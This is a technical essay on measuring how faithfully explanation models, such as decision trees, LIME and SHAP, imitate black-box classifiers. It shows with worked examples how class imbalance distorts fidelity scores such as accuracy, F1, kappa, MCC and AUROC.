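# Choosing a Fidelity Metric for Explanation Models, and How Class Imbalance Distorts It

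## What fidelity measures and what goes into the number

An explanation model is a simple, readable model that imitates a complex one, known as the black box. The black box may have too many parameters for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep its workings secret, but people who rely on its predictions can study the explanation model instead. How much they learn about the black box depends on fidelity, which is how closely the two models agree. A fidelity figure depends heavily on how the evaluator measures agreement, above all when the black box rarely predicts one of its classes.

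The term "explanation model" comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which proposed treating any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. Many papers use "surrogate" for the same thing.

### Global and local explanation models

A global explanation model imitates the black box on all inputs. One common choice is a shallow decision tree, which puts each input through a short series of questions ("Is the patient over 70?") and ends in a predicted class. Another is a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one contribution per feature:

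$$\theta(E(x)) = \phi_0 + \phi_1(x_1) + \dots + \phi_d(x_d)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the explanation model's output for an input $x$ with $d$ features. Each $\phi_i$ is a smooth curve fitted to the data, and $\theta$ is a fixed function, such as the logit, that puts the output on a scale where contributions add. A reader can plot each curve to see how the prediction changes with a feature such as age.

A local explanation model imitates the black box only around one input, usually a case whose prediction somebody wants to understand. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* In its usual form for tables of data, LIME makes several thousand copies of the input with random noise added, obtains the black box's prediction for each copy, and gives nearby copies more weight than distant ones. It then fits a linear model with few features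 to the weighted predictions. Formally, LIME looks for the model $E$ that minimizes

$$L(B, E, \pi_x) + \Omega(E)$$

where $B$ is the black box, $L$ is the disagreement between the two models weighted by closeness to $x$ (the $\pi_x$), and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. A longer explanation can usually follow the black box more closely, so the two terms pull against each other.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, also produces a linear model for each input. The model's coefficients are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a total fairly among players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the total is the black box's prediction.

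### Agreement with the black box, not with the truth

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define the fidelity of $E$ to $B$ on $N$ inputs as

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(B(x_i), E(x_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is now any measure of performance. If $L$ is 1 when the two models predict the same class and 0 otherwise, fidelity is simply the share of inputs on which they agree. Some measures, such as AUROC, compare inputs with one another and do not reduce to an average over single inputs. For those the formula is shorthand for a score on the whole set. The true label appears nowhere in it.

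The definition goes back to Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree from a trained neural network. It labels every training example with the class that the network predicts, and when a branch has too few examples for a good split, it generates more inputs for the network to classify. At each step, TREPAN expands the node where fidelity could increase the most. It calculates this potential increase by multiplying the estimated share of inputs that reach a node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree.

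Craven and Shavlik measured the trees' accuracy and fidelity on the same test examples. Accuracy was the percentage of examples that the tree classified correctly, and fidelity was the percentage for which the tree predicted the same class as the network. Across four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7% for recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) to 95.9% for a data set of Congressional votes.

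In the promoter result, the network was right on 90.6% of examples and the tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%, so the tree's fidelity was lower than its accuracy. Because there are only two classes, these three figures determine how the errors overlap. Both models were wrong on about 3.8% of examples, only the tree on 8.7%, and only the network on 5.7%. The shared mistakes raise the tree's fidelity, while the examples that only the tree got right lower it.

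Measuring fidelity against the network's outputs is correct if the aim is to learn what the network does. But *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) points out that an explanation model may faithfully reproduce the network's errors, so fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate tests. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examined explanation models for networks that predict a quantity, and found that several with high fidelity predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

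### Four choices behind every fidelity figure

To measure fidelity, an evaluator has to choose which black-box output to use as the reference, where to set the threshold between classes, which inputs to compare the models on, and which metric to use to turn the comparisons into a number.

Most classifiers compute a probability and then derive a class from it, so either can be the reference output. The class carries less information. In Burger's example, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become class 1. An explanation model that outputs 0.51 where the black box outputs 0.99 therefore matches its class but misses its probability by 0.48. In one study, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted local explanation models to the black box's probabilities and global ones to its classes.

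The threshold is usually 0.5, mostly out of habit. Scores just either side of it, such as 0.49 and 0.51, count as complete disagreement despite being nearly equal. Moving the black box's threshold also changes which inputs belong to the positive class, and so changes the labels the explanation model is compared against. The explanation model needs a threshold too, and its raw output may not be a probability. LIME, for example, fits a regression, which can return values below 0 or above 1.

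Practice varies most over the inputs, or more exactly over the evaluation distribution, the distribution from which the test inputs come. For global explanation models the natural choice is held-out data, as in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. For local ones there is no agreed choice:

- Balagopalan and colleagues compare the two models only at the input under explanation. SHAP agrees with the black box there by construction, so long as both use the same features, and a perfect score is then no evidence about the surrounding region.
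- *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses synthetic data around the input and reports R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the explanation model accounts for.
- *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius and reports the root mean squared error between the two models' probabilities.

All three papers call the result fidelity, but comparing their published figures would not show which method is better. The region where fidelity is measured affects the result even for a single set of explanation models. In one of Burger's experiments, the average squared error close to the explained inputs was about twice the average over the whole neighbourhood.

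Fidelity also depends on the metric. Accuracy counts how often the two models predict the same class, AUROC depends only on how the explanation model ranks the inputs, and squared error depends on how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are. Balagopalan and colleagues reported several metrics and warned that class imbalance may affect them differently.

### The confusion matrix and the base rate

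When both models output one of two classes, each test input falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix, the standard table for scoring a classifier against true labels. To measure fidelity, the black box's class replaces the true label. "Positive" means the class of interest, usually the rarer one.

The example below concerns 1,000 patients in intensive care, with death as the positive class. The row totals match a real black box, a logistic regression in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, but the split within each row is invented.

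| | Explanation model predicts death | Explanation model predicts survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black box predicts death** | 20 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 40 |
| **Black box predicts survival** | 10 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 960 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The usual names of the cells can be misleading here. A patient counts as a false positive if the explanation model predicts death and the black box does not, whether or not the patient actually died.

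The two models agree on 970 patients, a fidelity of 97% by accuracy, although the explanation model reproduces only half of the black box's predictions of death. A constant explanation model that predicts survival for everyone would agree with the black box on 960 patients, a fidelity only one percentage point lower.

What sets the constant model's score is the base rate, the share of test inputs that the black box itself puts in the positive class. This can differ a good deal from the share of positive cases in the data. Balagopalan and colleagues give both for four data sets:

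| Data set | Majority class in the data | Predicted by logistic regression | Predicted by neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Passing the bar exam | 95% | 75% | 88% |
| Death in intensive care | 88% | 96% | 92% |
| Reoffending | 55% | 65% | 62% |

In the intensive-care data, 88% of patients survived, but the logistic regression predicted survival for 96%. A constant explanation model that always predicts survival therefore has 96% fidelity, and an explanation model with 95% fidelity does worse. An evaluator who took the base rate from the data would put the constant model's fidelity at 88% and wrongly conclude that the 95% model had learned a lot about the black box.

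A black box can produce the gap between 88% and 96% without being faulty. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts death only for patients whose estimated risk of dying is above 50%. If 100 patients each have a 12% risk, a black box that estimates every risk perfectly will predict no deaths, although about 12 of the patients will die. When the features separate the classes poorly, the rarer class tends to make up a smaller share of the predictions than of the data.

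Training can also make a black box's predictions more balanced than the data, as the bar-exam row shows. Black boxes trained on the original data tended to predict failure for less than 1% of students, which made AUROC unstable from one run to the next. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore repeated examples of failing students until the two classes were equally common in the black box's training data. The logistic regression then predicted failure for 25% of students, though only 5% of students in the data set failed. The class balance that an explanation model faces therefore depends on how the black box was trained, and finding it requires counting the black box's predictions, not just reading a description of the data set.

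A low base rate also leaves little evidence about the rarer class. The intensive-care data set has 21,139 records, and the study held out a tenth of them for testing. The logistic regression predicts death for 4% of patients, which is roughly 85 in the test set. Any estimate of how well an explanation model reproduces the regression's predictions of death is based on those patients.

### How much practice varies

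*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviews methods for evaluating explanations automatically, without human subjects. It covers 362 papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. One group, "Output Faithfulness", measures agreement between the outputs of an explanation model and those of the black box, and draws on 34 papers.

That single group includes accuracy, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), mean squared error and other distances, Pearson correlation, Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) and an index of image similarity. Some papers test agreement over a whole data set, others test it in the neighbourhood of one input, and some report precision for individual rules. Moradi and Samwald's 2021 paper addresses imbalance specifically by calculating fidelity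 separately for each class. Even there, the reference may be either the true labels or the black box's predictions, and the intensive-care figures show how much class sizes can differ between the two.

Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that there is no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity, and that few metrics for explanations have a clear threshold for a good score. They separate output agreement from "Internal Faithfulness", a group with only three papers, which concerns whether the two models justify their predictions in similar ways. None of the output metrics would detect that two models give similar outputs for different reasons.

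The metrics in the output group can also give conflicting results for the same pair of models. Suppose an explanation model returns exactly half of the logistic regression's probability for every intensive-care patient. The Pearson correlation between the two models' outputs is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But with a threshold of 0.5 on both models, the explanation model never predicts death, since half of a probability cannot exceed 0.5. Its accuracy is 96%, the same as the constant model's, and its F1 score for predictions of death is 0.

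## Accuracy, precision, recall and other scores at a fixed threshold

Once both models output a class, every fidelity score is some combination of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Apart from the size of the test set, three numbers determine those cells:

- the base rate $b$
- recall $r$, the share of the black box's positives that the explanation model also calls positive
- the false positive rate $f$, the share of the black box's negatives that the explanation model calls positive

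The base rate $b$ depends on the black box and the test inputs. Only $r$ and $f$ describe how well the explanation model imitates the black box on each class, so a score that depends on $b$ can change even when the model imitates the black box equally well.

### Three explanation models of one black box

Suppose, as in the intensive-care example, that a black box flags 40 of 1,000 cases, a base rate of 4%. A constant explanation model flags nothing. A second, "broad" model flags 78 cases, 30 of the black box's 40 and 48 others. A third, "narrow" model flags 12 cases, all among the black box's 40.

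| | Constant | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags / wrong flags | 0 / 0 | 30 / 48 | 12 / 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Precision | undefined | 38.5% | 100% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Intersection over union | 0 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
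| Matthews correlation | undefined | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The constant model explains nothing about why the black box flags a case, yet it has higher accuracy than the broad model. It disagrees with the black box on 40 cases, while the broad model disagrees on 58 (10 missed flags and 48 wrong ones). Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag adds one agreement and each wrong flag removes one, so an explanation model has higher accuracy than the constant model only if more than half of its flags are correct (a precision above 50%). When positives are rare, even a model that finds most of them can have a precision below 50%.

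### The formulas

Let $q = br + (1-b)f$ be the share of all inputs that the explanation model flags. The last column below shows what happens as the base rate rises while $r$ and $f$ stay fixed, for an explanation model that is better than random but makes both kinds of error ($0 < f < r < 1$).

| Score | Formula | As the base rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $br + (1-b)(1-f)$ | falls if $r < 1-f$, rises if $r > 1-f$ |
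| Precision | $\dfrac{br}{q}$ | rises |
| F1 | $\dfrac{2br}{b+q}$ | rises |
| Intersection over union | $\dfrac{br}{b+q-br}$ | rises |
| Balanced accuracy | $\dfrac{r+(1-f)}{2}$ | stays the same |
| Cohen's kappa | $\dfrac{2b(1-b)(r-f)}{b(1-q)+(1-b)q}$ | rises, then falls |
| Matthews correlation | $(r-f)\sqrt{\dfrac{b(1-b)}{q(1-q)}}$ | rises, then falls |

Accuracy is an average of the agreement rates on the two classes, weighted by class size. At a base rate of 4%, the agreement rate on the negatives gets 96% of the weight. Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally.

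The effect on precision is easiest to see as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{r}{f}$$

The broad model flags 75% of the cases that the black box flags and 5% of the rest, a ratio of 15 to 1. But the black box leaves 24 cases unflagged for every one it flags, so the odds that a flag from the broad model is correct are only 15 to 24.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, is the number of cases that both models flag divided by the number that at least one flags. It is common in image analysis and work on neurons. It equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so the two scores always rank explanation models in the same order, although intersection over union is lower except at 0 and 1, where they are equal.

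Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = bq + (1-b)(1-q)$$

Two models that independently flagged 4% and 7.8% of cases would agree on 88.8% of them. The broad model reaches 94.2% agreement, which is 5.4 percentage points above that baseline out of a possible 11.2, so its Cohen's kappa is 0.48. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between the two models' outputs, written as 0s and 1s.

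*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sorts 22 scores of this kind by whether they change with the base rate when the true and false positive rates are fixed. Eleven change, including accuracy, precision, F1, kappa and MCC. The 11 that don't include recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy.

### Moving the base rate

If the black box flagged 500 of the 1,000 cases and the broad model's two rates stayed the same, the broad model would flag 375 of those 500 and 25 of the other 500. The next table gives the broad model's scores at this and other base rates.

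| Base rate | 1% | 4% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.2% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy of a constant model (majority class) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 13.2% | 38.5% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Intersection over union | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
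| Matthews correlation | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

As the base rate rises from 4% to 50%, accuracy drops by nine points while precision more than doubles. Someone comparing the two data sets by accuracy would conclude that the explanation model imitates the black box less well on the second, and someone using precision would conclude the opposite, even though the model treats each class the same way on both. Kappa and MCC both peak at 0.73, at base rates of about 31% and 33% respectively, and decline on either side.

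Baygin and colleagues lowered the base rate even further, from 50% to 0.1%, while holding recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%. Precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008, F1 from 0.842 to 0.016, kappa from 0.700 to 0.014, and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074.

Holding $r$ and $f$ fixed is a simplification, because changing the test inputs usually changes them too. If an evaluator adds 10,000 easy cases that neither the black box nor the broad model flags, the false positive rate falls from 5% to 0.4%, because the same 48 wrong flags are now a share of 10,960 negatives. Accuracy rises to 99.5%, still just below the constant model's 99.6%, and balanced accuracy rises from 85% to 87%. Precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union do not change, because their formulas exclude cases that neither model flags. A change in class sizes alone therefore does not affect balanced accuracy, but adding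 easy negatives raises it.

### What each score leaves out

Accuracy reflects the number of disagreements but not the class in which they occur. The narrow model's 28 disagreements are all missed flags, while most of the broad model's 58 are wrong flags. The narrow model therefore explains little about why the black box flagged 28 of the 40 cases, and its 97.2% accuracy doesn't show this.

Precision ignores every case the explanation model doesn't flag. The narrow model has 100% precision but only 30% recall. A model that flagged a single case, correctly, would also have 100% precision, with 2.5% recall. A model that outputs scores can often gain precision by raising its threshold until it flags only the highest-scoring cases. Similarly, when an explanation is made of separate rules, a rule's precision describes only the inputs that the rule covers.

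Precision is undefined for the constant model, which makes no positive predictions, because the calculation is 0 divided by 0. Some software returns 0, and some evaluators drop the value. Dropping it is risky when a published figure is an average over many explanation models, because the models that never predict the positive class are left out of the average.

Recall has the opposite weakness. Flagging all 1,000 cases gives a recall of 100%, with a precision of 4% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

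F1 is high only when precision and recall are both reasonably high, so neither extreme scores well. But it leaves out agreement on negatives and does not show which kind of error is more common. The broad and narrow models have similar F1 scores, 0.51 and 0.46, although the broad model's errors are mostly false positives and the narrow model's are mostly false negatives.

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often a flag is wrong. The broad model scores 85%, but 48 of its 78 flags, or 62%, are wrong. At a base rate of 1%, its balanced accuracy would still be 85%, but 87% of its flags would be wrong. This happens because balanced accuracy gives a wrong flag much less weight than a missed one. In the 1,000-case example, one missed flag lowers the score by 1.25 percentage points and one wrong flag lowers it by about 0.05, a ratio of 24 to 1. Balanced accuracy therefore suits an evaluator who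 cares about the rarer class as a whole better than a reader who will use the explanation model to predict which cases the black box will flag.

An average over classes can also hide a large difference between them. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, re-examined a competition in which 37 teams classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the teams by average recall over the three classes, which is the multiclass form of balanced accuracy. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed system had much more even recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and higher accuracy, but its average recall was 1.2 points lower. These systems predicted human labels rather than a black box's outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for fidelity.

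### Swapping the positive class

The choice of positive class is a convention, and some scores depend heavily on it. If the evaluator of the 1,000 cases makes "not flagged" the positive class, the base rate becomes 96%. The models' predictions don't change, but the broad model's precision rises from 38.5% to 98.9%, its recall from 75% to 95%, and its F1 from 0.51 to 0.97.

The swap also changes the order of the models. Before it, the broad model had the best F1 (0.51), followed by the narrow model (0.46) and the constant model (0). After it, the narrow model has the best F1 (0.986), followed by the constant model (0.980) and the broad model (0.969). With the common class as the positive one, F1 has the same flaw under imbalance as accuracy, even though it is often recommended as a fix. It is easy to choose the common class by mistake, because much software treats the class labelled 1 as positive,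 and a data set may use 1 for the common outcome.

Accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC are the same whichever class is treated as positive. Averaging F1 over both classes makes it symmetrical too, and the result is called "macro F1". Opitz points out that two formulas share this name. One averages the F1 scores of the two classes, giving 0.74 for the broad model. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages, giving 0.76. The gap is small here but can reach 0.5. In one competition, a team trained and validated its system with one formula, not knowing that the organisers used the other.

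### The case for kappa and Matthews

Evaluators who want a single number often use kappa or MCC. Both are 0 for any explanation model that flags cases at random, however many it flags, because random flagging makes $r$ equal to $f$. Kappa is also 0 for the constant model. MCC is undefined there because its denominator is zero, but software commonly returns 0. A reader can therefore recognise a worthless explanation model without knowing the base rate, which is impossible with accuracy. Opitz calls this property complete chance correction, and only kappa and MCC have it among the scores he compares. Balanced accuracy also has a fixed baseline, but it depends on the number of classes, at 50% for two and 33% for three.

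Parts of the literature strongly support MCC. *SoftMCC* (2026) summarises a series of papers, mostly by Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, that promote it as more informative than accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy on imbalanced data. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives two reasons to favour MCC: it is high only when the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, and swapping the classes does not change it. MCC is also used to evaluate explanation models. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) fit fast imitations of computationally demanding engineering and social simulations. When the output is yes or no, such as whether a design is feasible, they check the imitation with MCC because it "remains meaningful under class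 imbalance".

Jacob Cohen designed kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges, neither of whom is assumed to be right. This is an argument for using it to measure fidelity, which is also agreement between two sources.

The two scores are closely related. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that with two classes kappa is the harmonic mean, and MCC the geometric mean, of the same two quantities. In the notation used here, these quantities are

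$$\frac{r-q}{1-q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{precision}-b}{1-b}$$

Kappa is the harmonic mean, and MCC the geometric mean, of recall and precision after each is rescaled so that random flagging scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Kappa is therefore a chance-corrected relative of F1. Rescaled recall and precision are 0.73 and 0.36 for the broad model, and 0.29 and 1 for the narrow model. A harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller value than a geometric mean does, so a large gap between the two lowers kappa more than MCC. As a result, the narrow model scores higher on MCC (0.54 to 0.51), and the broad model scores higher on kappa (0.48 to 0.45). Kappa and MCC are equal when there are as many missed flags as wrong flags.

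### The case against them

Neither score removes the effect of the base rate. The broad model's kappa ranges from 0.21 to 0.70 in the table above, although how it treats each class does not change. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about choosing language models to grade other models' answers, argues that chance correction can push kappa towards zero when one class is rare, even if the classifier does well on that class. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for medical data, describes kappa as unstable on imbalanced data and recommends reporting the percentage of agreement and a confidence interval with it. The effect has long puzzled researchers who study human judges. Baygin and colleagues give two tables that both show 85% agreement, but kappa is 0.70 in one and only 0.32 in the other because one class dominates the second table.

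*Balanced Accuracy* also argues that chance correction is irrelevant when the correct labels are known, since the aim is then to match the labels and not to measure consistency between two annotators. This argument applies only partly to fidelity. The black box's output is a known and fixed reference, but an evaluator still needs to distinguish real imitation from the high agreement that comes with a lopsided base rate. Chance correction is one way to do this, and comparison with a constant model is another.

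Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that the apparent size of MCC, like that of recall, precision and F1, depends on the base rate and on errors in the reference labels. Label errors mostly stop being a problem when the aim is fidelity, because the reference is whatever the black box predicts, but the dependence on the base rate remains. *Mind your prevalence!* rewrites MCC in terms of the base rate and the two agreement rates and derives a balanced version. With the base rate set to 50%, the broad model's MCC is 0.71 and the narrow model's is 0.42, the reverse of their order at 4%. Opitz shows that kappa with equal class sizes is just balanced accuracy on a different scale, so the same adjustment makes kappa redundant. With two classes, the adjusted kappa equals $r-f$, which is 0.70 for the broad model.

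Delgado and Tibau's main objection to kappa is that a worse classifier can sometimes get a higher value. If a confusion matrix has 20 false negatives and 10 cases in each other cell, kappa is −0.15 and MCC is −0.17. Raising the false negatives to 1,000 makes the imitation far worse, and MCC falls to −0.49, but kappa rises to −0.02. The problem is more limited with two classes than this example suggests, because extra disagreements can raise kappa only when it is already negative, which means the explanation model does worse than chance. With more classes, the anomaly is harder to rule out, and Delgado and Tibau found the widest gaps between kappa and MCC where the errors were concentrated in a few cells.

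Even with ordinary explanation models, MCC can score a random mixture of two models below both of them. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) sets out axioms that any sensible ranking of classifiers should satisfy. Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 can all produce such rankings. Kappa can do so only if the class sizes are fixed, and MCC cannot even then. The paper's framework includes hybrids that pick one of several models at random for each input. If a coin toss decides whether the broad or the narrow model handles each case, the expected result is 21 correct and 24 wrong flags. This hybrid's MCC is 0.47, lower than the two models' scores of 0.51 and 0.54. Its F1 and kappa both lie between those of the two models, as one would expect of a mixture.

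Another objection to MCC, that it is too strict, seems weak. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives an example with ten cases in which one mistake lowers MCC to 0.82 and three mistakes lower it to 0.36, although accuracy is still 70%. But these figures imply that four of the ten cases were positive, so a model that always predicted negative would have been 60% accurate, only slightly worse than 70%.

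The choice of score matters more when an evaluator uses it to set a threshold or choose among explanation models. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping groups and looked for the threshold that maximized each score. As the share of positives fell from 30% to 1%, the recall of the classifier with the best MCC fell from 77% to 32%. At 30%, this classifier flagged a case once its features were 1.7 times as common among positives as among negatives, but at 1% they had to be 19.7 times as common. Holzmann and Klar prove that kappa, F1 and intersection over union have the same tendency. Picking an explanation model by any of these scores can therefore favour one that misses most of what the black box flags.

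They propose modified scores with a parameter that limits the effect. The classifier that scored best on one version of their modified MCC still had 70% recall when positives made up 1% of cases. But their published rates imply that only about 9% of its flags were correct, compared with about 35% for the classifier with the best ordinary MCC. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether missed positives or wrong flags do more harm, which a formula can't determine.

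Kappa and MCC are clearly better than accuracy for comparing explanation models of the same black box on the same inputs, mainly because the constant model scores poorly on them. They work poorly for comparing results across data sets with different base rates. Neither shows what kind of error an explanation model makes. The broad and narrow models make different kinds of error, but their kappas differ by only 0.03.

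### Fidelity for each class

A simple alternative is not to combine the classes at all. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, calculate fidelity separately for each class $C$:

$$\text{Fidelity}(C) = \frac{\text{number of inputs that both models put in } C}{\text{number of inputs that the black box puts in } C}$$

This is recall, calculated with each class in turn as the positive one. The broad model's recall is 75% for flagged cases and 95% for the rest. The narrow model's is 30% and 100%, and the constant model's is 0% and 100%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two recalls. The two recalls are enough to show each model's weakness, but a reader also needs the base rate to work out how many flags are wrong.

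Imbalance was not Moradi and Samwald's reason for this, although Dembinsky and colleagues list it as a method for imbalanced data. Moradi and Samwald's formula uses only the black box's predictions as the reference. Their method explains one class at a time by finding combinations of feature values typical of the inputs the black box puts in that class. For a black box that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, "never married" is one of the values associated with earning $50,000 or less. The method chooses a small set of these combinations for each class by optimizing six quantities together: fidelity for the class, four measures of simplicity, and the number of inputs in the class that match at least one combination.

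The fidelity figure for one class does not count the inputs that the explanation model wrongly assigns to that class. An explanation model that labels every message as spam has 100% fidelity for spam, and its errors appear only in the figure for the other class. The figures are therefore informative only when reported for every class. For explanations of whole classes, Moradi and Samwald report only one number per data set, such as 85.1% for the income data and 88.1% for a collection of spam and ordinary text messages. The figures for the tabular data are also averages over three black boxes. Readers cannot tell from these results how well the method reproduced the rarer class.

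Fidelity scores are also coarse when classes are small. Moradi and Samwald use the same formula in *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020). One of their data sets has just over 550 articles on 26 hereditary diseases, and they hold out a tenth for testing. That leaves about two test articles per disease, and fidelity for a class with two test articles can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

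### What software calculates by default

Plain accuracy is still a standard choice despite this. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses it to define how faithfully a three-level decision tree imitates a classifier, as Craven and Shavlik did for their trees in 1995.

Some software also uses this definition. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.explainability.metrics.surrogate._classification*, part of an open-source toolkit for assessing AI systems, has a function that measures the fidelity of explanation models of classifiers. The function makes a single call to the accuracy function of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. Another function in the same file fits a decision tree to the black box's predictions and returns a table of scores. It calculates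 the tree's accuracy on the same inputs used to fit it, which tends to make agreement look better than it would on new inputs.

That second function guards against imbalance only by checking that the black box predicts at least two different classes, so a black box that flags one case in 1,000 passes. The table lists the tree's accuracy beside a reference value of 1, for perfect agreement, but does not list the accuracy of a constant model. For the 1,000 cases above, the toolkit's fidelity function would return 0.96 for the model that flags nothing and 0.942 for the one that finds 30 of the 40.

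## AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve

Accuracy, precision and recall depend on the threshold that turns an explanation model's score into a class. Evaluators who want to avoid relying on one threshold usually report the area under a curve that covers every threshold. The two common choices are AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Researchers disagree about which is better when one class is rare.

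### Scoring a ranking

To calculate AUROC as a measure of fidelity, an evaluator turns the black box's probabilities into classes, usually with a threshold of 0.5, and leaves the explanation model's scores as they are. AUROC is the chance that a random input from the black box's positive class has a higher score than a random input from its negative class, with ties counted as half.

Suppose that a black box puts three of ten inputs in the positive class, and that the explanation model ranks the ten as follows:

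| Rank | Explanation model's score | Black box's class | Negatives ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | positive | 7 |
| 2 | 0.90 | negative | |
| 3 | 0.80 | positive | 6 |
| 4 | 0.65 | negative | |
| 5 | 0.60 | negative | |
| 6 | 0.45 | positive | 4 |
| 7–10 | 0.30 or less | negative | |

Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs. The positive has the higher score in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

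The area under the ROC curve is the same number. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves down the list. In this example, recall is 1/3 before the first false positive, 2/3 after one of the seven negatives and 1 after three of them, which gives an area of 17/21. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, a reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale. Counting ties as half gave an area of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, because five categories record the reader's judgement only coarsely. A shallow decision tree's scores are also coarse, because all inputs that reach the same leaf are tied.

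Balagopalan and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it needs no threshold. When AUROC is used to measure fidelity, the explanation model needs no threshold, but the black box still does. AUROC also does not depend on the order of inputs within a class, so ranking two of the black box's positives in the wrong order does not lower an explanation model's AUROC.

### Explanation models that output only yes or no

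Some explanation models, such as a list of rules, output a class and no score. AUROC then equals balanced accuracy. With recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the positive in a random pair has the higher output with probability $r(1-f)$, and the two tie if the model flags both or neither:

$$\text{AUROC} = r(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[rf + (1-r)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1+r-f}{2}$$

The broad, narrow and constant models from the 1,000-case example therefore have AUROCs of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.5.

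A published AUROC may thus actually be balanced accuracy. *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* gives $(1+r-f)/2$ as the formula for the area in general. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) discusses a published AUROC of 0.748 for a calcium score used in cardiology. That value is based only on whether the score was at least 10, so it corresponds to a difference of 0.50 between recall and the false positive rate. A continuous score with bell-shaped distributions and the same AUROC could reach a difference of only 0.36 at its best threshold. Comparing a yes-or-no explanation model with one that outputs scores is therefore misleading unless the evaluator treats both outputs the same way.

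### A perfect ranking with the wrong decisions

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an explanation model can have an AUROC of 1 and still disagree with the black box on most decisions. Suppose the black box flags 40 of 1,000 cases, and the explanation model halves each of the black box's probabilities and adds 0.5. The order is unchanged, so AUROC and AUPRC are both 1. But every score is now above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the explanation model flags all 1,000 cases and agrees with the black box on only 40 of them, an accuracy of 4%.

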